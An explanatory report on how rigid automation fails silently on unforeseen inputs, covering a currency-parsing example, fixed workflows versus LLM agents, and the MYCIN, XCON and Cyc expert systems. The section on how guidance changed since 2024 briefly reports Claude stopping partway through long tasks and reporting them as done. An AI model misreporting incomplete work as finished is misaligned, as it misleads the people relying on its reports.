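# Silent Failure of Rigid Automation on Unanticipated Inputs, from Expert Systems to Robotic Process Automation

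## What is rigid automation, and when is its failure silent?

Rigid automation is software that follows steps and conditions that people wrote out in full beforehand and that stay the same in every situation. Examples include payroll programs, tax calculators, and scripts that copy records from one database to another overnight. Even a benefits system, which may hold thousands of rules and nested exceptions, is rigid if people wrote all of them. The category also includes expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow field, usually as if-then rules, and robotic process automation (RPA), in which bots follow a script to operate other programs through their screens and can go wrong when a screen changes.

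An unanticipated input to a program is an input, or a state of the program's surroundings, that its programmers did not provide for. It can be as ordinary as a supplier sending a credit note where the program expects an invoice, or a colleague uploading the same file twice.

Software is brittle if it performs well inside its intended scope but fails sharply just outside it, usually without detecting that it has crossed the boundary. McCarthy (1984) applied the word to expert systems in much this sense in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*.

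### Loud and silent failure

Whether a program has failed depends on what its output is compared with. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. Correctness here depends on the system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than on the written specification. So a program can match its specification and still fail because the specification had a gap, which people may discover only afterwards, through its consequences. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this makes some failures disputable, since somebody has to judge what the intention was. Unanticipated inputs make that judgement unavoidable, because a specification has no instructions for a case that its writers never considered.

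A silent failure is a wrong or missing result that raises no error signal anyone acts on, whereas a loud failure produces a crash, a rejection or an alert. Avižienis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures, but they reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all. In practice, people often notice that kind of failure soon because they were waiting for the output.

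The words "anyone acts on" matter in the definition because many programs write warnings to a log file. If nobody opens the file, the failure is silent in practice.

### An invoice amount, read three ways

Suppose a US company has a program that adds up its suppliers' invoices. The programmer worked only from American invoices and wrote a rule that a dot marks the decimals. The company then takes on a supplier in Germany, where a dot groups the thousands and a comma marks the decimals, so "1.250,00" means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. Some of the supplier's staff leave off the cents and write "1.250" for the same sum.

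When the program reaches "1.250,00", it raises an error because its rule doesn't allow a comma there. (The standard number conversion in the programming language Python does the same.) The run stops and the supplier has to wait for the money, but a clerk can use the error message to look for the cause.

The program reads "1.250" as one and a quarter without stopping, because the text is a valid number under the author's rule. The company's books now show a debt of €1.25 when it owes €1,250.

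After a few weeks of halted runs, a programmer changes the code so that it skips any row it cannot read and prints "Import complete" at the end. In this third outcome, a figure that should be in the books is missing, but none of the recorded figures is wrong.

| Row in the file | Amount meant | Original program | Program that skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | €840.00 | 840.00 | 840.00 |
| 1.250 | €1,250.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
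| 1.250,00 | €1,250.00 | error, run stops | row left out |
| Total | €3,340.00 | no total | 841.25, "Import complete" |

The same lines of code in the original program produce both the loud stop and the silent wrong value. The program's author did not choose which foreign notation would cause an error. That depends on whether the notation happens to look valid under the domestic rule, which is close to luck. The order of the rows also matters. If the program books each invoice as it goes, the €1.25 is already in the ledger when the error appears one row later, and the clerk who repairs the third row has no particular reason to check the second.

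Different checks catch different failures. Comparing the number of input rows (three) with the number of output rows (two) exposes the omission but misses the wrong value, because that row did come out. A total supplied separately by the German firm would expose both. An alert on any amount under five euros would catch the €1.25 but would also stop a genuine invoice for €1.25, which Avižienis and colleagues call a false alarm.

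Reversing the rule would not fix the problem either. An American fuel supplier may quote a price per gallon to three decimals, and the program would then read "1.250" as one thousand two hundred and fifty dollars. Interpreting the number correctly requires knowing who sent it as well as which characters it contains.

In their taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input activates it. The decimal rule was dormant before the German supplier arrived. It could sit in the code for years, pass every test and handle every American invoice correctly without giving the company any evidence about how the program would treat a European one.

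### Repeatability and correctness

If the original program runs on "1.250" a thousand times, it returns 1.25 every time. Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. Correctness means that the output is the one the system's purpose calls for, and a program can have either property without the other.

Repeatability lets a programmer reproduce a fault on demand, correct it and show that the correction holds. It also lets an auditor rerun last year's figures and get the same answers. But a repeatable test still covers only the inputs that somebody thought to test. Repeatable errors also do not cancel out. Every invoice in the unexpected notation goes wrong in the same direction until somebody notices. A clerk who types in amounts by hand is much less repeatable and will mistype a digit now and then, but would probably stop at an invoice of €1.25 for a pallet of machine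 parts.

### Fixed workflows and agents

The distinction is relevant again because developers now build automation around large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that can read and write ordinary language. An LLM can read an invoice in almost any layout, but the developer still has to decide who or what sets the order of the work.

Usage in this area was loose for some time. In a December 2024 blog post, Willison complained that most people who say "agent" assume that everyone else shares their definition. The post recommended, and shared its title with, *Building effective agents*, a new Anthropic guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. The guide distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance directs models and tools along a set path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its own tools. This report uses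 "agent" in the same sense, and "fixed workflow" to mean a system in which code written in advance decides the order of steps and calls a language model at some of them.

In one possible fixed workflow for the German invoices, code opens the file, a model extracts the amount from each invoice, and code checks that the result is a number and then books it. The sequence is the same for every invoice. An agent would instead receive the goal of booking the invoices, along with tools for opening files, searching past payments and writing to the ledger. It might look up what the supplier charged last month before it books anything, but nobody has fixed that step in advance.

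Anthropic describes several workflow patterns. In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and the developer can put a programmed check, called a "gate", between calls. Routing sorts inputs into categories and sends each to its own follow-up process. Other patterns run calls in parallel, or use one call to criticise another's draft until it is good enough. Anthropic also counts orchestrator-workers as a workflow, even though a central model splits the task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand, so the category's boundary was already a little blurred in 2024.

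In its guide, Anthropic advises developers to look for the simplest solution, which for many applications is a single well-prepared model call. When a task needs more than that, workflows offer "predictability and consistency for well-defined tasks", while agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted and no fixed path can be written down. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so Anthropic recommends testing them extensively in closed environments and setting limits such as a maximum number of rounds. The advice is based on work with dozens of teams, but the guide doesn't include measurements of how much more predictable the workflows were. Other companies give similar advice. Microsoft, for example, suggests in its developer documentation deciding for each step of a process whether code, a model or a person should determine the outcome.

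### How the guidance has changed since 2024

In late November 2026, a series of videos claimed that Anthropic had told developers to stop building agents. Ganglani (2026), in *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, checked the claim against the company's own posts and found no such reversal. The 2024 guide now has a note saying that much of the tooling it describes has changed, but the note does not change the distinction between workflows and agents.

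Ganglani is right about the distinction, but Anthropic has changed the order in which it tells developers to try things. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) presents workflows as a structure around agents, like an assembly line with a skilled worker at each station. It tells developers to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its instructions, and to split the task into a workflow only if the agent can't handle it reliably. In 2024, Anthropic recommended starting with a single model call and using agents for problems whose steps nobody could plan. Part of the change may be in the wording, since a "single agent call" in the newer text can be quite close to the older text's single model call. The newer text still says workflows make the process predictable, and it asks developers to define a fallback for each step in case it fails.

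Two posts from April 2026 go further and address rigidity directly. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) discusses the harness, the hand-written software that runs a model's loop, supplies its tools and enforces its limits. Harnesses contain assumptions about what the model cannot do, and those assumptions go out of date. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold at once, so engineers added code that cleared the text at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5, its successor in the same harness, did not do this, and the extra code had become useless. Anthropic's remedy is to hand more decisions to the model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6% once it could filter the output of its own tools. But Anthropic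 would keep some fixed steps, and suggests that the harness require a user's confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

By June the two categories had partly merged. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) introduced dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a program for the task and the program coordinates further copies of the model. Code decides the order of steps, as in a workflow, but no person wrote the code in advance, so this is not a fixed workflow in the sense used here. Anthropic wanted this structure because Claude sometimes stops partway through a long task and reports it as done, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. This is the same type of silent omission as the skipped invoice row.

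Advice to keep systems simple now also discourages elaborate multi-agent designs. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on such designs, then found that better instructions to a single agent worked equally well. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised developers to consider using fewer subagents, the helpers to which a main agent delegates work, and to move their tasks back into the main agent's loop.

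### What "predictable" covers

A fixed workflow runs its steps in the same order every time, but the model's answer at any step may vary. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a white paper for businesses, describes AI systems as non-deterministic for this reason. A fixed workflow is therefore somewhat less repeatable than the invoice program.

The argument against relying on that order is that people choose a workflow's steps before the inputs arrive, based on the inputs they can foresee. When an unforeseen input arrives, the workflow predictably runs the same steps, but that doesn't make the result correct or an error visible. If so, the long record of rigid automation is evidence about how fixed workflows will behave, and predictability is a weaker reason for choosing one than it sounds. How much weaker depends on how common unforeseen inputs are, how well the workflow handles them,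 and how well agents handle the same inputs. Such inputs may be rare in well-defined tasks, or the language model inside the workflow may handle many that an older program could not. Agents can also return wrong answers without any sign of trouble.

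## Why did expert systems give confident answers outside their rules?

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the mid-1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. It did as well as specialists in a blinded test, but it also recommended a treatment for cholera under which the patient would probably have died. Both results follow from how the program reached its recommendations.

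### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN held its medical knowledge in if-then rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (Van Melle, 1978) gives one such rule. If a bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Zero means that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against balances. Medical experts chose each rule's factor by judgement, and facts about the patient had factors too. An example in Shortliffe (1976), *Details of the Consultation System*, shows how the factors for rules and facts combine. Suppose MYCIN has recorded that an organism is gram-negative (1.0), rod-shaped (0.8) and aerobic (0.6), and a rule with a factor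 of 0.8 assigns such organisms to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The program takes the lowest of the three values, 0.6, as its certainty that the conditions hold, multiplies it by the rule's 0.8, and records the conclusion at 0.48. If any condition has a value of 0.2 or less, the program treats it as false and does not apply the rule.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. Every consultation began with the same rule, which was roughly that if an organism needed treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work against it and pick the best. To test that condition, the program looked for rules that concluded whether an organism needed treatment. One required the organism to be causing significant disease, so the program looked for rules about significance. One of those required the sample to come from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where a sample came from,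 so MYCIN prompted the physician for the answer. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. If the physician answered "unknown", the program ignored any rule that depended on the answer.

MYCIN could record information only about things its developers had named. In 1975 it had 65 attributes, such as the site of a culture or the identity of an organism, each with a description of its possible answers. The list of organisms eventually had 120 names. McCarthy called the set of things a program's variables can refer to its "ontology". MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

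### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with those of physicians. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records, including viral, fungal, tuberculous and bacterial disease. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The tenth set of prescriptions was the treatment the hospital's own physicians had given.

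Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had produced some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it was either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases with a treatable pathogen left uncovered |
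|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The original journal article, *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, gives the same scores for MYCIN and the faculty. MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. This suggests that it prescribed about as well as the specialists, but ten cases are too small a sample to show that it prescribed better. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. The hospital's physicians, who like MYCIN covered every treatable pathogen, gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

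All ten patients had infectious meningitis, for which MYCIN had a very detailed set of rules. The cases were hard but of the kind the program was designed for, so the scores give no evidence about how MYCIN would treat a patient whose main danger was something its rules did not cover.

### An unknown bacterium and a case of cholera

McCarthy's 1984 lecture describes how MYCIN responded at the limits of that scope. MYCIN was finished before scientists understood Legionnaires' disease and the *Legionella* bacteria that cause it. When a user entered a bacterium that was new to the program, it returned "unrecognized response". But when a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead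 long before then.

MYCIN's reply to the new bacterium was a loud failure, produced by a check that Shortliffe describes. The program compared each answer with the answers it expected to that question. If it found no match, it looked for a synonym in its dictionary and then tried to correct the spelling. If that failed too, it displayed a message that the response was not recognised, showed some sample answers and repeated the question. The programmers did not have to foresee *Legionella*, because any name that MYCIN could not match would trigger the same message.

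The cholera bacterium must have been on the list, since MYCIN recommended a drug for it. The program's rules required it to find a drug that works against the organism. Cholera kills mainly through loss of fluid, and a physician has to replace the fluid while the antibiotic takes effect. MYCIN had no rule about fluid loss, and no check could detect that such a rule was missing. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of McCarthy's lecture, adds that MYCIN's rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient afterwards. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but the program could not do so for a new case.

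Certainty factors did not help either. MYCIN gave a physician's answer a certainty of 1 unless the physician entered a lower number, so the cholera bacterium would normally be entered as a certain fact. All later factors measured the evidence for conclusions on the program's own list, not whether the list and the rules suited the patient. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the MYCIN team's own review, includes faulty data, faulty rules and a framework that lacks some necessary concept among the possible sources of uncertainty. The team used overlapping evidence so that one error in the data or rules would not decide the outcome, but it had no smooth way to correct an unsuitable framework.

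In another test mentioned in the review, McCarthy told MYCIN that a culture came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and that the patient was male. The program accepted this impossible combination, since each answer was valid for its own question. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing connected that rule to the site of the culture.

A critic ran these tests, and no patient was involved. MYCIN never went into routine use, partly because the computers that could run it were expensive and partly because physicians did not want to type answers to so many questions. There is therefore no record of how often it would have failed silently in a hospital. McCarthy himself expected a physician to notice that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the discussion after the lecture, printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*,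 he said it was not clear that MYCIN needed common sense, because the physician was supposed to supply it. By that reasoning, the advice on cholera was incomplete but usable. That defence assumes a physician who knows more than the program, but MYCIN's builders hoped to help physicians with limited experience of particular infections.

### Why rules seldom state their own limits

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed in *Expert Systems* that expert systems often do not specify the limits of their knowledge, even though writing down where each rule stops applying might seem enough to avoid the problem. William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, found one reason for this omission when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students.

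*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) discusses a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but the rule does not include this reason. A physician who knows it can weigh stained teeth against a life-threatening infection. MYCIN could not make that comparison because it had only the age limit.

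Physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. According to Clancey, the steps between the facts and the conclusion are generally the same from one problem to the next, so experts do not need to think them through or write them as conditions. Omitting these steps makes a rule short and efficient for ordinary cases, but it also removes the information that would show when a case is not ordinary.

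Some rules contain assumptions that are usually true. Clancey quotes a rule that applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that younger patients are not alcoholics and included the age condition to save a question. MYCIN tested conditions in order and stopped at the first one that failed. For a 16-year-old who drank heavily, it would drop this rule without asking about alcohol, and the recommendation would look complete.

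Adding missing conditions one at a time would improve such rules but could never complete them, because the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed are too numerous to list, and most matter so rarely that nobody thinks of them. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic* (McCarthy, 1989) gives a partial solution, using air travel as the example. Flying from one city to another succeeds if the traveller is in the first city and has a ticket, and a flight exists. If a traveller in Glasgow has a ticket, and there are flights from Glasgow to London and from London to Moscow, then the traveller can reach Moscow, provided that nothing goes wrong beyond what the stated facts imply. McCarthy formalized this proviso with a method called circumscription.

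If someone then adds that the traveller loses the ticket in London, the conclusion no longer follows, but a new plan that includes buying another ticket succeeds. This is an advance on ordinary deductive logic, in which a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. But it works here because McCarthy had written formulas for losing and buying tickets. If the traveller arrived in London during a strike, the original conclusion would still stand, because no formula covers the effect of a strike on a flight.

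A simpler method is the closed world assumption, which treats any statement missing from a database as false. A database that lists birds and aeroplanes as able to fly needs no entry for camels, because it is assumed that they cannot. This is reasonable when the database is complete, as an airline's own timetable should be, but riskier in medicine, where a result may be missing only because nobody has run the test.

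MYCIN's rule language let rule writers choose how to treat missing information. One test, THOUGHTNOT, required evidence against a statement. Another, NOTSAME, required only that the evidence for the statement be no higher than 0.2. A rule that used NOTSAME could therefore treat a statement as false when the program had no information about it.

People leave exceptions unstated too, but they expect others to mention them. In McCarthy's example, a customer who orders a bird cage can expect it to have a top, and has to tell the builder if the bird can't fly and doesn't need one. MYCIN accepted only answers to its own questions, so a physician could not volunteer that a patient was losing fluid fast. The team experimented with letting physicians describe a case in their own words, but the program missed many of the facts. McCarthy thought many applications would need programs with common sense,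 and the Cyc project later tried to encode it by hand on a very large scale.

### XCON, a system that kept up

XCON was a commercial success even though its rules were incomplete from the start. It began in 1978 as R1, a research program by the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The program checked each customer's order for a VAX-11 computer, which typically had about 90 components. It added or replaced parts to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. DEC had already failed three times to automate this job, at least partly because conventional programs were hard to change as staff learned more about the task.

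The first XCON prototype, which DEC tested in early 1980, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. By 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work. It configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, but that figure doesn't measure how many it configured correctly. Bobrow and colleagues report that configurations became more accurate and consistent, but do not give an error rate.

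DEC added about 2,500 rules after the prototype. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent extended the task to jobs such as laying out cables. A little under half refined what the program already did, which is well over a thousand rules and more than the whole prototype had contained. The prototype made so many mistakes that DEC almost cancelled the project three times, because people there expected something called an expert system to be an expert from the beginning.

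DEC had a procedure for dealing with the mistakes. A group monitored problem reports and sorted them into five types:

- a wrong description of a part in the database
- incorrect configuration knowledge
- incomplete configuration knowledge
- an error in the data that someone had entered
- confusion on the part of the person reporting the problem

For every type except confusion, a specific person was responsible for getting the right information and changing the system. Separating incorrect from incomplete knowledge was useful because someone has to correct a wrong rule, but write a new one when an order exposes a gap.

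This procedure depended on people noticing the mistakes, and in DEC's business they had good reason to. A configuration error that XCON did not flag could leave an order without a part, which could delay installation and therefore payment, since customers paid only after their machines were working. Bad medical advice may go unnoticed, because if a patient dies of cholera while taking an antibiotic, people may blame the disease and never check the advice.

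DEC's task was also closed in a way that medicine is not. The MYCIN team's review lists a "closed world" among the conditions that suit this kind of system, meaning that a reasonably small vocabulary covers the whole problem. DEC designed its own computers, so it could find out about a new model before customers ordered it. New products still required hundreds of new rules, but the company knew when they were coming and whom to ask about them, whereas new bacteria appear without notice.

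Even under these conditions, XCON remained expensive to maintain, although Bobrow and colleagues judged it well worth the cost. MYCIN had also depended on upkeep, and Yu and colleagues attributed part of its high score to frequent updates, some of them from medical journals too recent for any textbook. The team stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978, and Buchanan later called MYCIN's medical knowledge dated in *Expert Systems*, an overview for NASA. If a hospital had gone on using those rules, entering a newly discovered bacterium would still have produced "unrecognized response". But MYCIN would have accepted the name of a familiar bacterium that had since become resistant to the usual drug, and could have gone on recommending that drug.

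## Could a large store of common sense cure the brittleness? The Cyc project

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down by hand the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, in a form a computer could reason with. His project, Cyc, began at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, with an initial budget of $50 million, according to Copeland's *CYC*. In the mid-1990s it became a company, Cycorp, which Lenat ran until he died in 2023.

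### The hypothesis

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quoted McCarthy's complaint that expert systems are brittle and asked how people cope with situations they did not expect. They answered that when specialist knowledge fails to apply, people draw on increasingly general knowledge, though reluctantly, because it is less powerful. Some of this knowledge is facts found in an encyclopedia, and some is common sense that encyclopedia writers take for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People also borrow from unrelated fields by analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and try to contain it.

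On this view, an expert system is brittle because it has only special rules and no general knowledge to fall back on, and the cure is to give it a very large body of such knowledge. Lenat and colleagues saw no way to avoid encoding this knowledge by hand. They expected a program without it to learn very little, because people learn something new mostly by comparing it with what they already know. Lenat (1995) recalled that the team thought it had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

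### How general knowledge could repair a rule

The 1985 article gives the example of an expert who is building a medical system and enters this rule: if a doctor asks a patient "do you have X?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule works in many cases, but patients lie about some things and forget others, and the program then records a falsehood as a finding without warning. Normally somebody has to notice a wrong diagnosis, trace it to this rule and add an exception. The program can't help, because it represents the doctor's question only as a function that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", much like a laboratory test.

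Cyc would make the expert explain the question by pointing to its place among the general concepts already in the system. The expert chooses "querying". The program can then work out exceptions that nobody typed in:

1. It looks for a list of ways in which the interview question can fail, and finds none.
2. It consults the definition of such a list, which says to collect the ways in which each part of the action can fail.
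3. It assembles those parts from more general concepts. Querying is two-way communication, so the doctor sends the patient a question and the patient sends back an answer. Both also have to remember things.
4. It finds no recorded failures for these parts either, but another definition says that an action fails if one of its constraints does not hold.
5. It finds two constraints on communicating (the recipient can understand the message, and the sender wants to send it) and one on remembering (the memory is accurate).
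6. It negates each constraint for the doctor and for the patient.

This produces six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to give the true one. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered its significance or not wanted to ask the real question. Cyc can also infer that the last is unlikely, because doctors provide a service to patients.

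Nobody had to foresee these exceptions for this particular rule, but somebody had to write the three constraints that produced them, which would also serve any other rule about people asking questions. Lenat and colleagues mention an exception that the fragment of knowledge in their example could not produce, a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know", and they accept that no description of a real action is complete. So McCarthy's qualification problem remains, although each general statement now covers far more cases. The list of exceptions also doesn't show which one applies. Unless the program has a further reason to suspect this patient of lying, it must either accept the answer or doubt every answer it receives.

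Common sense seems likely to help also with MYCIN's advice to treat cholera with two weeks of tetracycline. A program containing the facts that severe diarrhoea drains the body of water and that people soon die without water could have predicted that the patient would die before the two weeks were over.

### CycL, defaults and microtheories

The first version of Cyc stored knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots. By the late 1980s the team had replaced them with CycL, a logical language that could express far more. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe the mature system. An assertion in CycL is a formula. "People love their children", for example, becomes

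(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ⇒ means "implies", so the formula states that every person loves each of their children. CycL also allows statements about other statements, which are necessary to express what one person believes another person wants.

Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with its other assertions until it reaches a contradiction. A daughter is a child and people love their children, so the person loves this daughter. A first step is a significant accomplishment. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and they smile when they are happy. This contradicts the assumption, so the person must be smiling, and the chain of steps serves as the explanation.

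The logic is sound, but the premises are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Nearly all of Cyc's assertions are defaults like this. Staff can state exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. For example, teachers typically sit down at work and gym teachers don't, but a gym teacher recovering from an injury may. When arguments conflict, Cyc uses further rules to choose between them and usually prefers the more specific one. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria speaks Basque. In reality, most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. A false assertion about the city would override a true one about the country, and the explanation would still look orderly.

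Millions of assertions written over decades are bound to contradict each other. Cyc deals with this by dividing them into contexts, or microtheories, each with its own assumptions about things such as time, place and whose beliefs are at issue. Jedi can therefore exist in the *Star Wars* context without contradicting the real-world context, where there are none. If a new assertion conflicts with an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can then work out in which contexts each assertion holds. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023.

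Such an expressive language makes reasoning very slow, so Cyc's engineers added specialised modules that each handle one type of problem quickly. One stores chains of location in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step. Another solves quadratic equations. There were 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. A general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any problem, remained as a last resort. Lenat says in a footnote that the team quietly switched it off about ten years before he wrote, after more than a million consecutive queries that reached it had run out of time.

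That footnote matters for the hypothesis because Cyc was supposed to cope with the unexpected by falling back on something more general, but its most general method of reasoning never finished in time to help. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, staff asked human experts what shortcuts they used and often wrote another module, which resembles the way DEC maintained XCON. Running out of time is at least an easy failure to see, since Cyc returns no answer. If an exception is missing, Cyc draws the default conclusion as usual and gives no warning.

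### What the team built

Lenat and colleagues planned to carefully encode about 400 varied encyclopedia articles, together with the common sense needed to understand them. A larger staff would then add the rest of a 30,000-article desk encyclopedia by copying and editing. At one paragraph per person per day, they estimated this would take about 150 person-years. They predicted that the number of new common-sense concepts needed for each article would fall from dozens to about 0.1.

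By 1995 the project had taken about a person-century of work and, by Lenat's count, contained a million hand-made axioms. In a later essay for Cognitive World, he gave a figure of 15 million pieces of knowledge, including "If you own something, you own all its parts". The 2023 account reports tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years of work, more than 13 times the original estimate. Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history published in 2025, puts the total at 30 million rules and the cost at 200 million dollars.

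Lenat had expected the store to reach a critical mass by the mid-1990s, after which Cyc would collect most further knowledge itself by reading and learning. That did not happen, and in 2023 staff were still checking every axiom by hand before adding it. Assertions and concepts are different units, so these totals do not directly test the prediction of 0.1 new concepts per article, but they give little sign that the work was diminishing.

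### How people tested it

The 1985 article proposed testing the hypothesis by connecting Cyc to expert systems and measuring how much they improved, and by counting how often analogy let a program handle a situation that would otherwise have made it fail. A lack of improvement in the connected programs would not necessarily have refuted the hypothesis, because the article allowed that Cyc might simply not be large enough yet. No published study appears to have carried out either test at scale. Lenat and Marcus still list analogy among the abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, but give no example of Cyc using it to solve a problem.

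Outsiders rarely had the chance to test Cyc with their own questions. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, did so in a short session in 1994, and told Stanford Magazine that neither its knowledge nor its reasoning was as good as advertised. This was one sceptic's impression of a system that later grew at least tenfold, so it is weak evidence about the mature Cyc.

Project Halo, sponsored by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, made a more formal comparison in 2003. Cycorp and two other teams each encoded about 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus, and their systems then answered questions they had not seen before. The organisers reported that all three performed at about the level of the median human candidate. Cyc did no better than the other two systems, which had far less common-sense knowledge. However, the questions covered material the teams had just encoded,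 so the exam was not meant to test how well a system could fall back on general knowledge.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a commercial Cyc system for the Cleveland Clinic that finds patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and receive a list of candidates with the reasoning behind each choice. Lenat said in a 2019 talk that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries had been in the system before the project began. If so, general knowledge saved the developers much work. But they had also added medical knowledge and a special interface for this task, and the figure doesn't show how Cyc handled queries they had not prepared for.

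Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, reported that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. He suggested that its team choose any task it liked and show Cyc excelling at it. A year earlier, he and Gary Marcus had complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Cycorp made access harder in 2017 by withdrawing OpenCyc, a free subset of the system, and it has continued to sell applications whose details are mostly secret. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, admired Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it.

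Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because after 40 years there is no evidence that it has general intelligence. That is a fair verdict on Lenat's larger ambition, but the claim about brittleness is narrower. A program could fall far short of general intelligence and still prevent some of the mistakes expert systems make. In 1995 Lenat wrote that experience would settle whether applications needed Cyc. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, which quotes this remark 30 years later, treats the question as still open. The failure of 2,000 person-years of work to produce a convincing public demonstration is evidence against hand-coding as a practical method, but the value of general knowledge remains largely untested.

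### The defence, and the evidence from language models

By 2023 Marcus had joined Lenat in defending Cyc, mainly by contrasting it with large language models. They argue that training makes these models produce text that is plausible but not always correct. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each assertion. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc often lacks broad or deep enough knowledge, is often too slow, and handles ordinary language less well than chatbots do.

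They therefore propose combining the two, with Cyc checking a model's statements and the model drafting new assertions for Cyc. An early attempt at drafting went badly when GPT-3 translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into CycL. The result looked almost right, but it made the date the thing that touched the object. Checking had gone better in a medical project, where Cyc looked for chains of cause and effect that might explain statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases. Some chains implied a further symptom, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of these predictions were correct.

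Their examples of missing common sense quickly became outdated, since newer language models answer such questions easily. Their argument about explanations has held up better, although an explanation exposes an error only if someone reads it and knows enough to object.

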